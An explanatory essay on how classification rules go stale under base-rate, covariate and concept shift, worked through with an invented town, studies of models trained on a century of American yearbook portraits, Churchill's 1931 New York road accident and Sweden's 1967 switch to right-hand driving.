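# Stale categories: why classification rules that worked in one time or place fail in another

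## How a classification rule works and the three ways it can go out of date

To classify something is to assign it to one of several kinds using observable features. A passer-by who sees long hair from behind and takes the person for a woman is classifying, as is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, or a program that separates spam from other email. Any such procedure is a rule, and the observable feature it relies on, such as hair length, is a cue. A rule operates in an environment, which is a particular population in a particular period, with whatever regularities link cues to classes there. The base rate is the share of that population that belongs to a given class, such as the share who are women, whatever their hair length.

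A classification rule can be very accurate in the environment where it formed and inaccurate in another, even though the rule itself has not changed. A rule is stale when it no longer fits the environment where people use it. That environment can change in three main ways, and simple arithmetic is enough to tell them apart.

### An invented town

In an invented town of 1,000 people, half are women. Of the 500 women, 475 (95%) have long hair, as do 25 (5%) of the 500 men. A long-haired person in the town is therefore a woman with probability 95%, because 475 of the 500 long-haired people are women. Someone who calls every long-haired person a woman and every short-haired person a man gets 950 of the 1,000 right.

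In a barracks, also of 1,000 people, 10% are women and each sex wears its hair exactly as in the town. Of the 100 women, 95 have long hair, as do 45 of the 900 men, so a long-haired person is now a woman in 95 cases out of 140, or about 68%. This is base-rate shift, in which the classes become more or less common but each class still looks the same. The rule still gets 950 people right (95 women and 855 men), as in the town, so a commander who checks only that total finds nothing wrong, though nearly a third of the people the rule labels as women are men. Calling everyone a man would get 900 right, only 50 fewer than the rule. If women fell below 5% of the barracks, a long-haired person would more likely be a man.

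The same thing happens to spam filters. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka describes a filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used on mail that is only 10% spam. If such a filter caught 95% of spam and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary mail, then by the same arithmetic as in the barracks, about a third of the messages it flagged would be ordinary mail.

Fashion can also change in the town while the split between women and men stays even. If 60% of women and 20% of men now have long hair, that is 300 women and 100 men, so a long-haired person is a woman with probability 75%. This is concept shift: the same observed features now point to a class with a different probability, here because the classes themselves look different. The rule now gets 700 people right. Its age doesn't explain all of that loss, because someone who learned the rule afresh in the changed town would still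 guess "woman" for long hair, with 75% confidence instead of 95%, and would also get 700 right. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a machine-learning model that has fallen out of date and data that have become harder to classify. Its plots of American school portraits show male and female pictures overlapping more in later decades.

The remaining kind of change is covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between observed features and class stays the same. Suppose that a few townspeople have always worn hats that hide their hair, women as often as men, so an observer can only guess their sex. Then hats come into fashion, and 400 people wear them, regardless of sex or hair length. The rule still classifies 570 of the 600 bareheaded people correctly, the same rate as before. Guessing at random gets about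 200 of the 400 people in hats right, which brings the total to 770. Visible long hair still indicates a woman 95% of the time, but more people now fall into the group for which hair gives little help. A fashion for medium-length hair would have the same effect, provided that medium-length hair had always been about as common on men as on women and remained so.

### The same changes in symbols

Write X for what an observer can see of a case and Y for its class. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination, for instance 0.475 for "long hair and a woman" in the original town. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the two ways of splitting it into factors, which are equivalent as arithmetic:

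P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

The bar means "given". P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X|Y) describes how each class looks (95% of women have long hair). P(X) is the mix of cases. P(Y|X) is what the user of a rule wants to know, such as the chance that this long-haired person is a woman. Setting the two products equal gives Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X). For the barracks, that is 0.95 × 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.68.

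Machine-learning researchers use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distribution where a rule formed and the one where it is in use. The term comes from a 2009 book of that name, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela and others. With a prime for the new environment, the three kinds are:

- Base-rate shift: P′(Y) ≠ P(Y), but P′(X|Y) = P(X|Y). There are more or fewer women, and women and men look as they did.
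- Covariate shift: P′(X) ≠ P(X), but P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X). Observers meet a different mix of appearances, and each appearance means what it did.
- Concept shift: P′(X|Y) ≠ P(X|Y) and P′(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). The classes look different, and a given appearance means something else.

A base-rate shift also changes P(Y|X), which is how 95% became 68%. So finding that long hair now predicts the class with a different probability is not enough to establish a concept shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) separates the two by requiring the base rate to stay fixed in a concept shift, at least in problems where the class produces the features. After a base-rate shift, someone who knows the new base rate can correct the old probabilities with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes. This correction doesn't work after a concept shift,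 because the relation between features and class has changed in some unknown way.

When the cue is a measurement, such as hair length in centimetres, a base-rate shift also moves the best cut-off. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, centred on −1.5 and 1.5. When the two classes are equally common, the best cut-off is midway between them. When the right-hand class grows to 80% of cases, the best cut-off moves left, towards the rarer class. They also show the best cut-off moving under covariate shift, but this doesn't fit their own definition, under which P(Y|X) stays the same. The best verdict for a given X depends only on P(Y|X), so the best cut-off should stay the same too. The main danger of covariate shift for a fitted rule is that it can bring in many cases of a type that was rare when the rule formed, where nobody had reason to notice that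 the rule was wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how to name shifts like the one in the hat example. Moreno-Torres and colleagues sort problems by the direction of causation. In credit-card fraud, they say, the user's behaviour determines the class, while in medical diagnosis the disease produces the symptoms. They allow covariate shift only where features determine class. Long hair doesn't make someone a woman, so on a strict reading of their scheme the fashion for hats is a concept shift, since P(X|Y) has changed and P(Y) hasn't. The looser definition, which depends only on whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same, suits the user of a rule better, because the user relies on P(Y|X).

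Other names vary just as much. Base-rate shift is also called label shift, prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). "Concept drift" is usually a synonym for concept shift, but Iovine and colleagues use it for any change in P(X,Y) that affects a model's predictions. One definition of covariate shift collected by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, and co-written by one of them, required P(Y|X) to change, the opposite of the usual meaning.

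An observer may be unable to tell which shift has happened. Suppose someone at the barracks gate can count hair lengths but cannot check anybody's sex, and finds that 14% have long hair, against 50% in the town. If each sex wears its hair as before (base-rate shift), women make up 10% of the barracks. If instead 95% of long-haired people and 5% of short-haired people are still women (covariate shift), women make up 17.6%. Both explanations fit the count. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* makes the general point that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish base-rate shift from covariate shift from data alone. The observer needs to know something else, such as how armies recruit.

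### Ranking cases and getting the odds right

Many rules output a probability, such as a 70% chance that a person is a woman, rather than just a class. These probabilities can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a rule separates the classes, whatever probabilities it assigns. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member of the class scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a rule is well calibrated, about 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of being a woman are women.

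A rule can keep its discrimination and lose its calibration. Here are six invented people at a choir and six at a chess club, to whom a rule gives the same six scores:

| Stated probability of "woman" | Choir | Chess club |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | woman | woman |
| 0.85 | woman | man |
| 0.75 | woman | woman |
| 0.65 | man | man |
| 0.50 | woman | man |
| 0.30 | man | man |

The choir has four women and two men, hence eight ways of pairing a woman with a man, and in seven of them the woman has the higher score. The AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The chess club has two women and four men, again eight pairs, and again the woman scores higher in seven. By this measure the rule ranks people equally well in both places. But the six probabilities add up to 4.0, so anyone who trusts them expects four women. The choir has four and the chess club has two. (Six cases allow only this crude check on the total.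 A proper test of calibration needs many cases at each level of stated probability.)

The hair rule can now go through the same test in all four of its environments.

| Environment | Chance that a long-haired person is a woman | People classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original town | 95% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Barracks with 10% women | 68% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Town after hair fashions change | 75% | 70% | 0.70 |
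| Town with 40% of people in hats | 95% | 77% | 0.88 |

The AUC compares one woman with one man, so it depends only on P(X|Y), not on how many of each there are. It therefore stays at 0.95 in the barracks, even though the old 95% for long hair becomes badly wrong. When hats spread, a rule that gives 95% for long hair, 50% for a hat and 5% for short hair stays perfectly calibrated, but its AUC drops to 0.88. The change of fashion damages both calibration and AUC. Anyone who monitors a rule by a single figure, whether accuracy or AUC, can therefore miss a shift that would show up in another. How much a shift matters depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

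### Validity in an environment

Long before machine learning took up the problem, the psychologist Egon Brunswik defined the strength of a cue as its correlation, in an organism's customary surroundings, with the thing it indicates. He called this "ecological validity" in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). In one of his examples, on the perception of distance, Stanford Seidner had measured photographs from a popular magazine and found that objects higher up in the picture tended to be farther away, with a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation was about 0.4 for the number of things lying between two objects and about 0.2 for brightness. The figure for each cue came from only 75 instances in 12 pictures, and Brunswik warned that the figures might need considerable revision. People's looks were weaker cues to what they were like, and correlations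 of 0.10 or 0.15, such as that between height and IQ, were among the best established.

The correlation between long hair and being a woman is 0.90 in the invented town, 0.78 in the barracks, and 0.41 in the town after the change of fashion. A cue's ecological validity therefore depends on the environment. Measuring it takes what Brunswik called the "coolheaded gathering of a representative array of information" (reprinted in Wolf, 2005, *Brunswik's original lens model*), including cases where the cue misleads. A person who remembers only the cases where hair gave the right answer will overrate hair as a cue.

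Brunswik distinguished a cue's validity from its utilization, the weight that an organism gives to it. In a well-adjusted organism, the most valid cues carry the most weight. But weight can exceed validity, as he thought it probably does in many social stereotypes. This can happen when a cue goes stale, because a habit formed when the correlation was 0.90 may persist after it has fallen to 0.41. Brunswik's remedy for weak cues was to use several that can substitute for one another. This also gives some protection against change, as long as the cues don't all go stale together.

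(The phrase "ecological validity" has itself drifted. Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, defines it as the degree to which a research setting represents, or generalises to, the real world. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, credits that sense to Martin Orne and defends both.)

Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer applied the same idea to whole rules rather than single cues. They study heuristics, simple decision rules that use little information. One of their examples sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm. It was more accurate than some complex statistical methods. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (2000), they call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment. On this view,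 a heuristic can be judged only in relation to a particular environment.

A tennis novice using the recognition heuristic bets on the player whose name is familiar. Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, report that novices' collective recognition predicted the winner in 72% of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, against 69% for the official experts' ratings. The heuristic works because people talk about players who win. That reason doesn't apply when a name is famous for something else, and people seem to sense this. Few of them use name recognition to judge the size of Chernobyl, which is known for its nuclear accident.

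The older research tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky stressed the errors that heuristics cause. Todd and Gigerenzer reply that such errors come from using a heuristic in the wrong environment. That is fair, but users still need to know which environment they are in, and Todd and Gigerenzer concede that how people tell remains an open question. They also claim that simple heuristics are robust to environmental change, but much of their support is that simple rules predict new cases well. That is a milder test, because the new cases come from the same environment as the old ones.

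A long record of success cannot close this gap. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect unobserved cases to follow the pattern of observed ones. Logic doesn't, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*). Experience doesn't either, because to argue that past regularities will continue since they generally have so far is to assume that the future resembles the past, which was the point in question. Hume's argument needs only a conceivable change, so it applies to bread and billiard balls as much as to hair. But the hair rule rests on custom, and customs do change, fast enough for old photographs to show it.

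## Telling sex from a school portrait, 1905 to 2013

American high schools have photographed their graduating classes in much the same pose for over a century. Researchers can therefore fit a rule to real faces from one period and try it on another, as in the example of the invented town. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) built the collection that all the studies below use. They downloaded 949 yearbooks that libraries had scanned, cut out the portraits of final-year students, and kept only the faces looking straight at the camera. That left 37,921 portraits from 115 schools in 26 states, dated 1905 to 2013. Women make up 53.4% of them.

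The labels also came from the pictures. A program sorted the faces into male and female, and paid online workers settled the difficult cases. If the workers mistook a long-haired boy for a girl, he is labelled a girl in the data, so every accuracy figure below measures agreement with a program's or a worker's judgement of appearance.

Ginosar and colleagues averaged each decade's portraits pixel by pixel to see what changed, and used an algorithm to find the hairstyles and glasses most typical of girls in each decade. The 1930s had finger waves, the 1940s and 1950s pin curls, and the 1960s the bob and the flipped "winged" cut. Long hair, Afros and bouffants came in the 1970s, perms and fringes in the 1980s and 1990s, and long straight hair in the 2000s. Boys wore a suit by default throughout the 20th century. Unfortunately, the hairstyle analysis left out boys, and boys with long hair are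 an obvious possible explanation for the errors described below.

Smiles changed as well as hair. Ginosar and colleagues measured how far the corners of the mouth turn up and found that smiles grew broader from the 1900s to the 1950s, shrank somewhat in the 1960s, and then grew again. Girls smiled more than boys in every decade, so a broad smile was always some evidence that the student was a girl. But a cut-off that worked in 1910 would probably misclassify many smiling boys in 2000 as girls.

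Period style is strong enough for a program to date the portraits by it. Ginosar and colleagues trained a network on girls' portraits from 1928 to 2010, and its guesses for unseen yearbook portraits were off by a median of 4 years. It got the exact year right 11.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance. On 56 head shots of female celebrities, the median error was 9 years, and it got the exact year right for only one (1.79%). They suggest that celebrities may wear their hair differently from the general public, or that 56 pictures are too few.

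### A rule from before 1971

The best-known measurement of staleness on these portraits comes from *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of tests for how well machine-learning models hold up over time. Yao, Choi and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network on portraits from 1930 to 1970, each shrunk to 32 by 32 grey pixels. The network was right on 97.99% of held-out portraits from the same years but on only 79.50% of portraits from 1971 to 2013, so its errors rose from about one in fifty to one in five. In its worst year its accuracy was 63.09%, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

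The loss of 18 points is less typical than it looks, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of dividing years and kept the one that gave the biggest gap between the earlier and later periods. That choice is reasonable for a test meant to be hard. They also averaged only three training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 6 points on the later portraits.

Rules learned from most other starting years held up much better for some time afterwards. Iovine and colleagues went through the portraits year by year, training models with seven methods and comparing accuracy in the training year with accuracy in the years that followed. Averaged over all starting years, accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points. For the worst starting years, it fell to between 56% and 77%, depending on the method.

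*Modyn* (Böther et al., 2023) describes software for retraining models as new data arrive, and uses the yearbooks as one of its tests. The team updated a network with each new year of portraits and tried every version on every period. The main problem was the 1970s, where versions updated only on earlier portraits lost accuracy. Versions updated on recent portraits also did badly on the earliest ones.

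### The drift matrix

The fullest study so far is Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*. It compares 21 models on the portraits, using a grid that they call a temporal drift matrix. Each row is a model trained on everything up to a certain year, and each column is a year on which they tested it. Here is an invented grid with three years instead of their 104:

| Trained through | Tested on 1950 | Tested on 1970 | Tested on 1990 |
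|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 96% | 78% | 84% |
| 1970 | 95% | 90% | 88% |
| 1990 | 95% | 91% | 94% |

The diagonal (96, 90, 94) gives accuracy on the last year of training, measured on portraits held back from training. Its average, 93.3%, is the model's own-period score. The cells to the right of the diagonal (78, 84, 88) give accuracy on years after training ended, and their average, 83.3%, is the future score. Holzinger and Colletti call the 10-point difference decay. The cells to the left of the diagonal show whether the model is still accurate on earlier years. Accuracy does not always fall steadily along a row. For example, the invented 1950 model does better on 1990 than on 1970.

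For the real grid, Holzinger and Colletti trained each model afresh for each of the 104 years that had enough pictures, using 70% of all portraits up to that year, and repeated this with five random seeds. Twelve of the 21 models learned from the portraits alone and differ in the assumptions about images that their designers built in. A perceptron takes the pixels as one long list, with no information about which of them lie side by side. A convolutional network applies small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so that the same local detail counts wherever it appears. Residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, which make deep versions easier to train. Vision transformers compare patches of the picture and have few assumptions built in. The other nine models are large networks that other teams had already trained on big, general image collections. Holzinger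 and Colletti kept these networks unchanged, or "frozen", and fitted only a final step that turns their output into "male" or "female".

The table gives seven of the 21. The own-period column is the sum of the future score and the decay that Holzinger and Colletti report. The last column, added here, gives the share of the model's lead over guessing (50%) that it lost.

| Model | Own period | Future years | Points lost | Share of lead over guessing lost |
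|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Residual, large | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| Perceptron, medium | 85.7% | 73.0% | 12.7 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Vision transformer, medium | 76.2% | 66.1% | 10.1 | 39% |
| Perceptron, small | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The frozen models as a group lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that best separate boys from girls in one period are also the most specific to that period, so the models that use them best go stale fastest.

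They also plotted accuracy against the number of years between the end of training and the test. The convolutional and residual networks start near 90% and fall most steeply. The curves then converge and cross, and at the widest gaps every model is close to guessing. But only the models with the earliest training cut-offs could be tested a century later, and those models never worked. The ones trained on 1905 alone scored between 40% and 70% on test pictures from that year, always in exact multiples of ten, which is consistent with a very small test set. On later years they scored between 45% and 51%. The right-hand end of the plot is therefore very little evidence of how a good rule loses accuracy over time. Convolutional networks trained through 1944 still averaged 80% over the later years up to 2013.

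### An old rule or harder pictures?

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the later portraits being harder to classify, as in the town after its hair fashions changed, rather than from an old rule. Yao and colleagues attribute the loss to the old rule. When they trained on portraits from all years instead of just the early ones, accuracy on the later portraits rose to 94.57%, about 3 points below the original network's score in its own period. That figure is probably too high because, by their own counts, the test set contains every portrait from the later years, so the retrained network had apparently seen most of its test pictures during training. Even so, it got only 78.57% right in its worst year.

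Iovine and colleagues attribute more of the drop to the pictures. Around 1970, one of their models fell from about 99% on its own year to about 77% on the following years, which was still about 90% of what models retrained for those years achieved. The retrained models must then have averaged about 86%. By these rounded figures, roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder pictures and 9 from an outdated rule. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Iovine and colleagues looked at the years just after 1970, and Yao and colleagues looked at everything up to 2013.

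The drift matrix supports the idea that boys and girls were harder to tell apart in yearbook portraits from the 1970s, at least at 32 by 32 pixels. Holzinger and Colletti's large convolutional network, when trained on portraits up to and including 1978, classified 85.9% of the held-out 1978 portraits correctly. The same design trained through 1944 got 97.1% right for 1944. Staleness can't explain the difference, because each network was tested on the last year of its training period. The 1978 test set is small, at around 155 portraits if the late 1970s are evenly covered, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 11 points.

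Accuracy then recovered. The same network, trained through 1978 and not updated, averaged 91.4% on later years. All five families of models did better on those years than on 1978 itself, by between 1 and 6 points, whereas a steady decline would have produced the opposite. Yao and colleagues likewise report higher accuracy on 1991–1996 than on 1981–1986, but the graph they cite comes from a set-up in which they kept updating the models, so the updates may explain some of that recovery.

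If boys grew their hair in the 1970s and cut it again later, a rule like "long hair means a girl" would fail for a decade or so and then start working again without anyone having repaired it. The age of a rule would then be a poor guide to how stale it is, because fashions can come back and how well the rule works depends on how much the present resembles the period in which it formed.

Researchers disagree on what to call the change. Böther and colleagues class it as covariate shift, in which only the mix of appearances changes, while Holzinger and Colletti see both covariate and concept shift. The answer depends on how much of the picture the rule uses. For someone who looks only at hair length, the 1970s bring a concept shift, because the same length now indicates a girl less reliably. Someone who looks at the whole face may still recognize a long-haired boy as a boy, just of a type that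 was rare before. The network trained on all years did well on the later portraits without being told their dates, which suggests that much of the change was covariate shift.

### Do the sharpest models go stale fastest?

Holzinger and Colletti's claim is correct for the yearbooks when the loss of accuracy is measured in percentage points. The large convolutional network lost 13.7 points and the small perceptron lost 7.1. The convolutional network's error rate nearly tripled, from 7% to 21%, while the perceptron's rose by about a quarter, from about 31% to 38%.

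Yet the small perceptron would not be a better choice. It started at 69% accuracy on a two-way choice, only 19 points above chance, and lost 37% of that lead. The convolutional network lost 32% of its lead. DINOv3-S, which Holzinger and Colletti single out as the steadiest of the frozen models, lost half of its small lead. The more accurate models also stayed ahead. Ranking the 21 models by accuracy in their own period gives the same first fourteen places and the same last three as ranking them by accuracy on future years. Three of the four models in between change places. One of these, a frozen vision transformer, started 2.8 points ahead of the small perceptron and finished half a point behind it.

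Built-in assumptions don't explain the losses well either. The medium and large perceptrons have no more information about neighbouring pixels than the small one, but they scored about 85% in their own period and lost 12 to 13 points, much like the smallest convolutional network, which lost 12.3. Loss correlates with initial accuracy, whatever the model's design. Holzinger and Colletti concede that their model families are not matched for size, which partly confounds size with design.

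Some of the decay may come from the averaging. A model trained through an early year is tested on many later years, so weak early models count for more in the future score than in the own-period score. By the yearly counts in *Wild-Time*, only 732 of the portraits date from before 1930, so the early models had very little to learn from. Suppose a model guesses at random when its training stops in any of the first ten years, and is right 97% of the time on every year, past or future, when its training stops later. This model never goes stale, but on a grid of 104 years it would score 92.5% in its own period and 88.4% on the future, an apparent decay of 4.1 points. If it reached only 70% instead of 97%, the apparent decay would be 1.8 points. The more accurate model appears to age faster only because its accuracy rises more after the first ten years. An effect of this size would explain about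 a third of the difference in decay between the convolutional network and the small perceptron.

Comparing models within a single row of the grid avoids this problem. Among models trained through 1944, the frozen ones lost the most accuracy, falling 21.4 points on average, from 88.6% to 67.2%. The convolutional networks fell 16.7 points, from 97.0% to 80.3%. So the frozen models, which look steadier over the whole grid, were less steady here and also less accurate from the start.

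Holzinger and Colletti ran the same comparison on two collections of text, and one of them, a set of Amazon reviews, gives their claim better support. The models had to predict each review's star rating from its wording, and were scored by average squared error in stars, so lower is better. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, had some of the lowest errors on reviews from the period they were trained on and the largest increases afterwards. One of them, trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, began with an error of 0.790, which grew to 1.073 on later reviews. A much simpler model, which ignores word order, went from 0.885 to 0.986 and so ended with the lower error. With all training periods averaged together, though, the same recurrent network was still ahead, at 0.797 against 0.834. In the other text task, sorting research papers into seven subjects, the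 models trained on the task did equally well at the start and declined by about the same amount.

The statistician David Hand made the general case for simple rules twenty years earlier, in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He argued that a simple classifier captures most of what separates the classes, and that each refinement adds less than the one before. Later refinements also fit the finer details of the population, which are the most likely to change. A small advantage measured on fresh cases from the same population may therefore be gone by the time anyone uses the rule. In one of his examples, on bank loans, a decision tree started out better than a simpler linear rule, but its advantage faded.

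Miller and colleagues found something close to the opposite in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They tested large numbers of image models on both familiar data and data from changed conditions, including satellite photographs from later years. In most cases, models that scored higher on the familiar data also scored higher on the changed data, and the two scores followed a nearly straight line once the researchers had stretched the accuracy scale near its ends. There were exceptions, notably a task with tissue slides from different hospitals.

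Later work has made the exceptions more important. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues found real data on which the models that did better on data like their training set did worse on data from other sources. They argued that earlier studies could have missed this because of how they chose their models. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Sanyal and colleagues showed that mislabelled training examples together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual correlation.

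The yearbook results are much closer to Miller's line than the conclusions of *Drift Happens* suggest. Hand is right that a lead can shrink: the large convolutional network was 23 points ahead of the small perceptron in its own period and 17 ahead on future years. But his warning concerns small leads, and most of those survived here too. The large convolutional network's lead over the large residual one grew from 2.7 points to 2.9. For someone who has to choose a model for these portraits and leave it in place for years, accuracy today is a good guide to which model will be best later, but a poor guide to how accurate that model will still be.

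### Is hair the cause?

There is little evidence that long hair explains all of this. Böther and colleagues offer changing hairstyles only as a hypothesis for the drop in the 1970s. Holzinger and Colletti mention hairstyles, clothing and image quality, and say they have not isolated the cues responsible.

The researchers made saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect a model's output. For the large convolutional network trained through 1950, the marks are scattered over the cheeks and mouth. For the same network trained through 1970, they form two bright spots at the eyes. A residual network's marks spread over the middle of the face, and those of a large perceptron cover the whole frame, including the background. The researchers don't describe hair as standing out in any of these maps.

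That isn't enough to rule out hair. The maps are averages over selected portraits from one test year, and they show where a model is sensitive but not what it responds to there. A network might also use hair in a diffuse way that leaves no bright spot. Still, the maps point towards other cues that changed over time. Smiles show in the cheeks and mouth, and Ginosar and colleagues found that smiles changed a great deal and differed between the sexes. Glasses sit at the eyes, and the same researchers list a distinctive style of glasses among the marks of girls' portraits in the 1960s.

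The students changed too. Fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds finished high school in the early 1900s, and almost 50% did by the end of the 1960s. Until the middle of the century, the standard high school left out most African Americans, especially in the South. A network trained on the earlier portraits may have failed on later ones partly because its training data included few similar faces, regardless of hairstyle. And if the program and workers who assigned the labels also mistook long-haired boys for girls, some of the errors that the studies count in the 1970s portraits come from wrong labels.

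Researchers could settle much of this with the portraits they have. They could measure whether the misclassified boys of the 1970s had longer hair than the boys the network classified correctly. Or they could cover the hair in every picture, retrain the network on the years up to 1970, and see whether the drop remains.

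## Looking the wrong way for traffic

The side of the road that people drive on can change completely at a border, or at a fixed hour on a fixed day, whereas hairstyles change over years and never for everyone at once. After either kind of traffic change, a pedestrian whose habit had always been correct will look the wrong way before crossing.

On the evening of 13 December 1931, Winston Churchill was looking for his friend Bernard Baruch's house on Fifth Avenue in New York. He stopped his taxi on the Central Park side to cross to the houses opposite. In *My New York Misadventure*, Churchill (1932) writes that he got out near the middle of the road and "instinctively" looked left. He saw headlights about 200 yards away, judged that he had time, and started across, believing that danger could come only from that side. A car travelling at 30 to 35 miles an hour then hit him from the right.

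Fifth Avenue carried traffic in both directions. On such a road, the direction to watch depends on how far across the pedestrian has got:

| | First half of the crossing | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| England (drives on the left) | cars come from the right | cars come from the left |
| United States (drives on the right) | cars come from the left | cars come from the right |

Churchill had only the second half of the road to cross, where looking left would have been correct in England. If the car he saw on his left was on its proper side, it was in the half he was leaving, so he was probably hurrying away from a car that would have passed behind him.

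If we treat the habit as a classification rule, the cue is the half of the road and the class is the direction that cars come from. The link between the two is reversed in America, an extreme concept shift, whereas the change of fashion in the invented town only weakened the hair rule. Ignoring overtaking and turning cars, the AUC of Churchill's rule drops from 1 to 0, far worse than guessing. Yet his rule is easier to repair, because swapping left and right makes it perfect again, while nobody in the town could restore the hair rule's old accuracy.

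Churchill must have known which side Americans drive on, since his taxi had just spent most of an hour driving on it. He was also late and impatient, and the road was dark and wet, so habit may be less to blame than he said. But his account shows how looking the wrong way can seem to work. He looked for a car and found one, so he had no reason to suspect his mistake.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden, with 8 million people and about 2 million vehicles, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on Sunday 3 September 1967. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters had wanted to stay on the left. But neighbouring countries drove on the right, cross-border traffic was growing fast, and parliament voted for the change in 1963. David Baldwin, an American road official who was in Stockholm for the switch, described it in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* (1968).

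Workers replaced or added about 220,000 road signs and altered about 800 traffic signals. Where they could, they put up copies of the old signs on the right-hand side well in advance, so that drivers would have less to learn at once. Road markings were harder, because the new ones would be visible for some time while people still drove on the left. The authorities painted them white and told drivers to obey the old yellow markings until the change and the white ones afterwards.

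Every household received a 32-page pamphlet, according to Popular Science, and a song telling Swedes to keep to the right reached number five in the charts. Trivector's *Dagen då vi bytte sida* (2015) ("The day we changed sides") says the mass media could reach about 90% of the population. Campaign workers visited isolated, old, sick and disabled people at home and produced special material for people who were deaf, had poor sight or didn't speak Swedish.

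Most driving was illegal from one to six that Sunday morning. At 4:50 the few vehicles still out, such as ambulances, buses and taxis, had to stop on the left, then move to the right and wait until five. For the first days, nearly 150,000 volunteers in white cuffs stood at both ends of busy crossings to remind pedestrians of the new rules.

### Why practice could do harm

The planners taught the new rules in advance but postponed practice because they decided that early training could do more harm than good. In simulations, drivers who switched from left-hand to right-hand traffic and back made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left. A questionnaire among Swedes who had driven abroad and come home gave the same result. Early training would therefore have sent people back onto Swedish roads with a new habit that was still wrong there.

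In other simulations, drivers who moved to a new environment at the time of the changeover made fewer errors than drivers who stayed where they were. But when they returned to familiar surroundings, they made more errors than those who had stayed. So the planners advised against changing surroundings after the switch.

Baldwin gives no error rates or numbers of drivers for any of these simulations, so the effects may be small. A plausible explanation is that familiar places prompt the old habit. A driver in a strange town encounters few of these prompts and does well without having unlearned anything, while a driver who stays at home encounters them from the first day and has to learn to resist them. If this explanation is right, driving faultlessly for a while somewhere new is poor evidence that the driver has unlearned the old rule.

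### The fall in deaths

Popular Science reports 157 accidents across Sweden on the day of the change, far fewer than usual, and only a few were serious. But the day was a Sunday, and most people could not drive until six and then drove slowly, so the count is weak evidence about the months that followed.

The annual figures need some care too. Popular Science gives 1,313 road deaths for 1965, while a West German yearbook table, *Straßenverkehrsunfälle mit Personenschaden und Verunglückte*, gives 1,313 for 1966. Both are right, because the official Swedish series in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015) has the same number for both years:

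| Year | Road deaths in Sweden |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,313 |
| 1966 | 1,313 |
| 1967 | 1,077 |
| 1968 | 1,262 |
| 1969 | 1,275 |
| 1970 | 1,307 |

Deaths fell by 18% in the year of the change, and by 1970 they were almost back where they had started.

Some of the fall probably came before the change. Swedes drove on the right for only the last 120 days of 1967. At the average daily rate for 1966, about 432 people would have died in 120 days. For the change to explain all 236 fewer deaths, the toll in those days would have had to drop by 55%. Baldwin does describe fatal accidents in the first two months as much below the usual rate for the season. But since 1 January a new law had also required pedestrians to obey traffic signals and use nearby crossings. And deaths fell by 11% in Finland and 8% in Great Britain that year, though neither country changed sides. (They rose by 7% in Norway and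 6% in Denmark.)

Swedish road deaths also fell much more than the number of crashes did. The number of people injured fell by only 2%, from 21,430 to 21,001. In the first two months of right-hand traffic, the total number of accidents was about average, though fatal accidents were well down. Slower traffic would produce this pattern, and the government had lowered speed limits for the change. It cut 50 km/h limits to 40 and set the limit on most other roads at 60 for two days and then 70. By the end of October the authorities had raised the limit on those other roads to 80.

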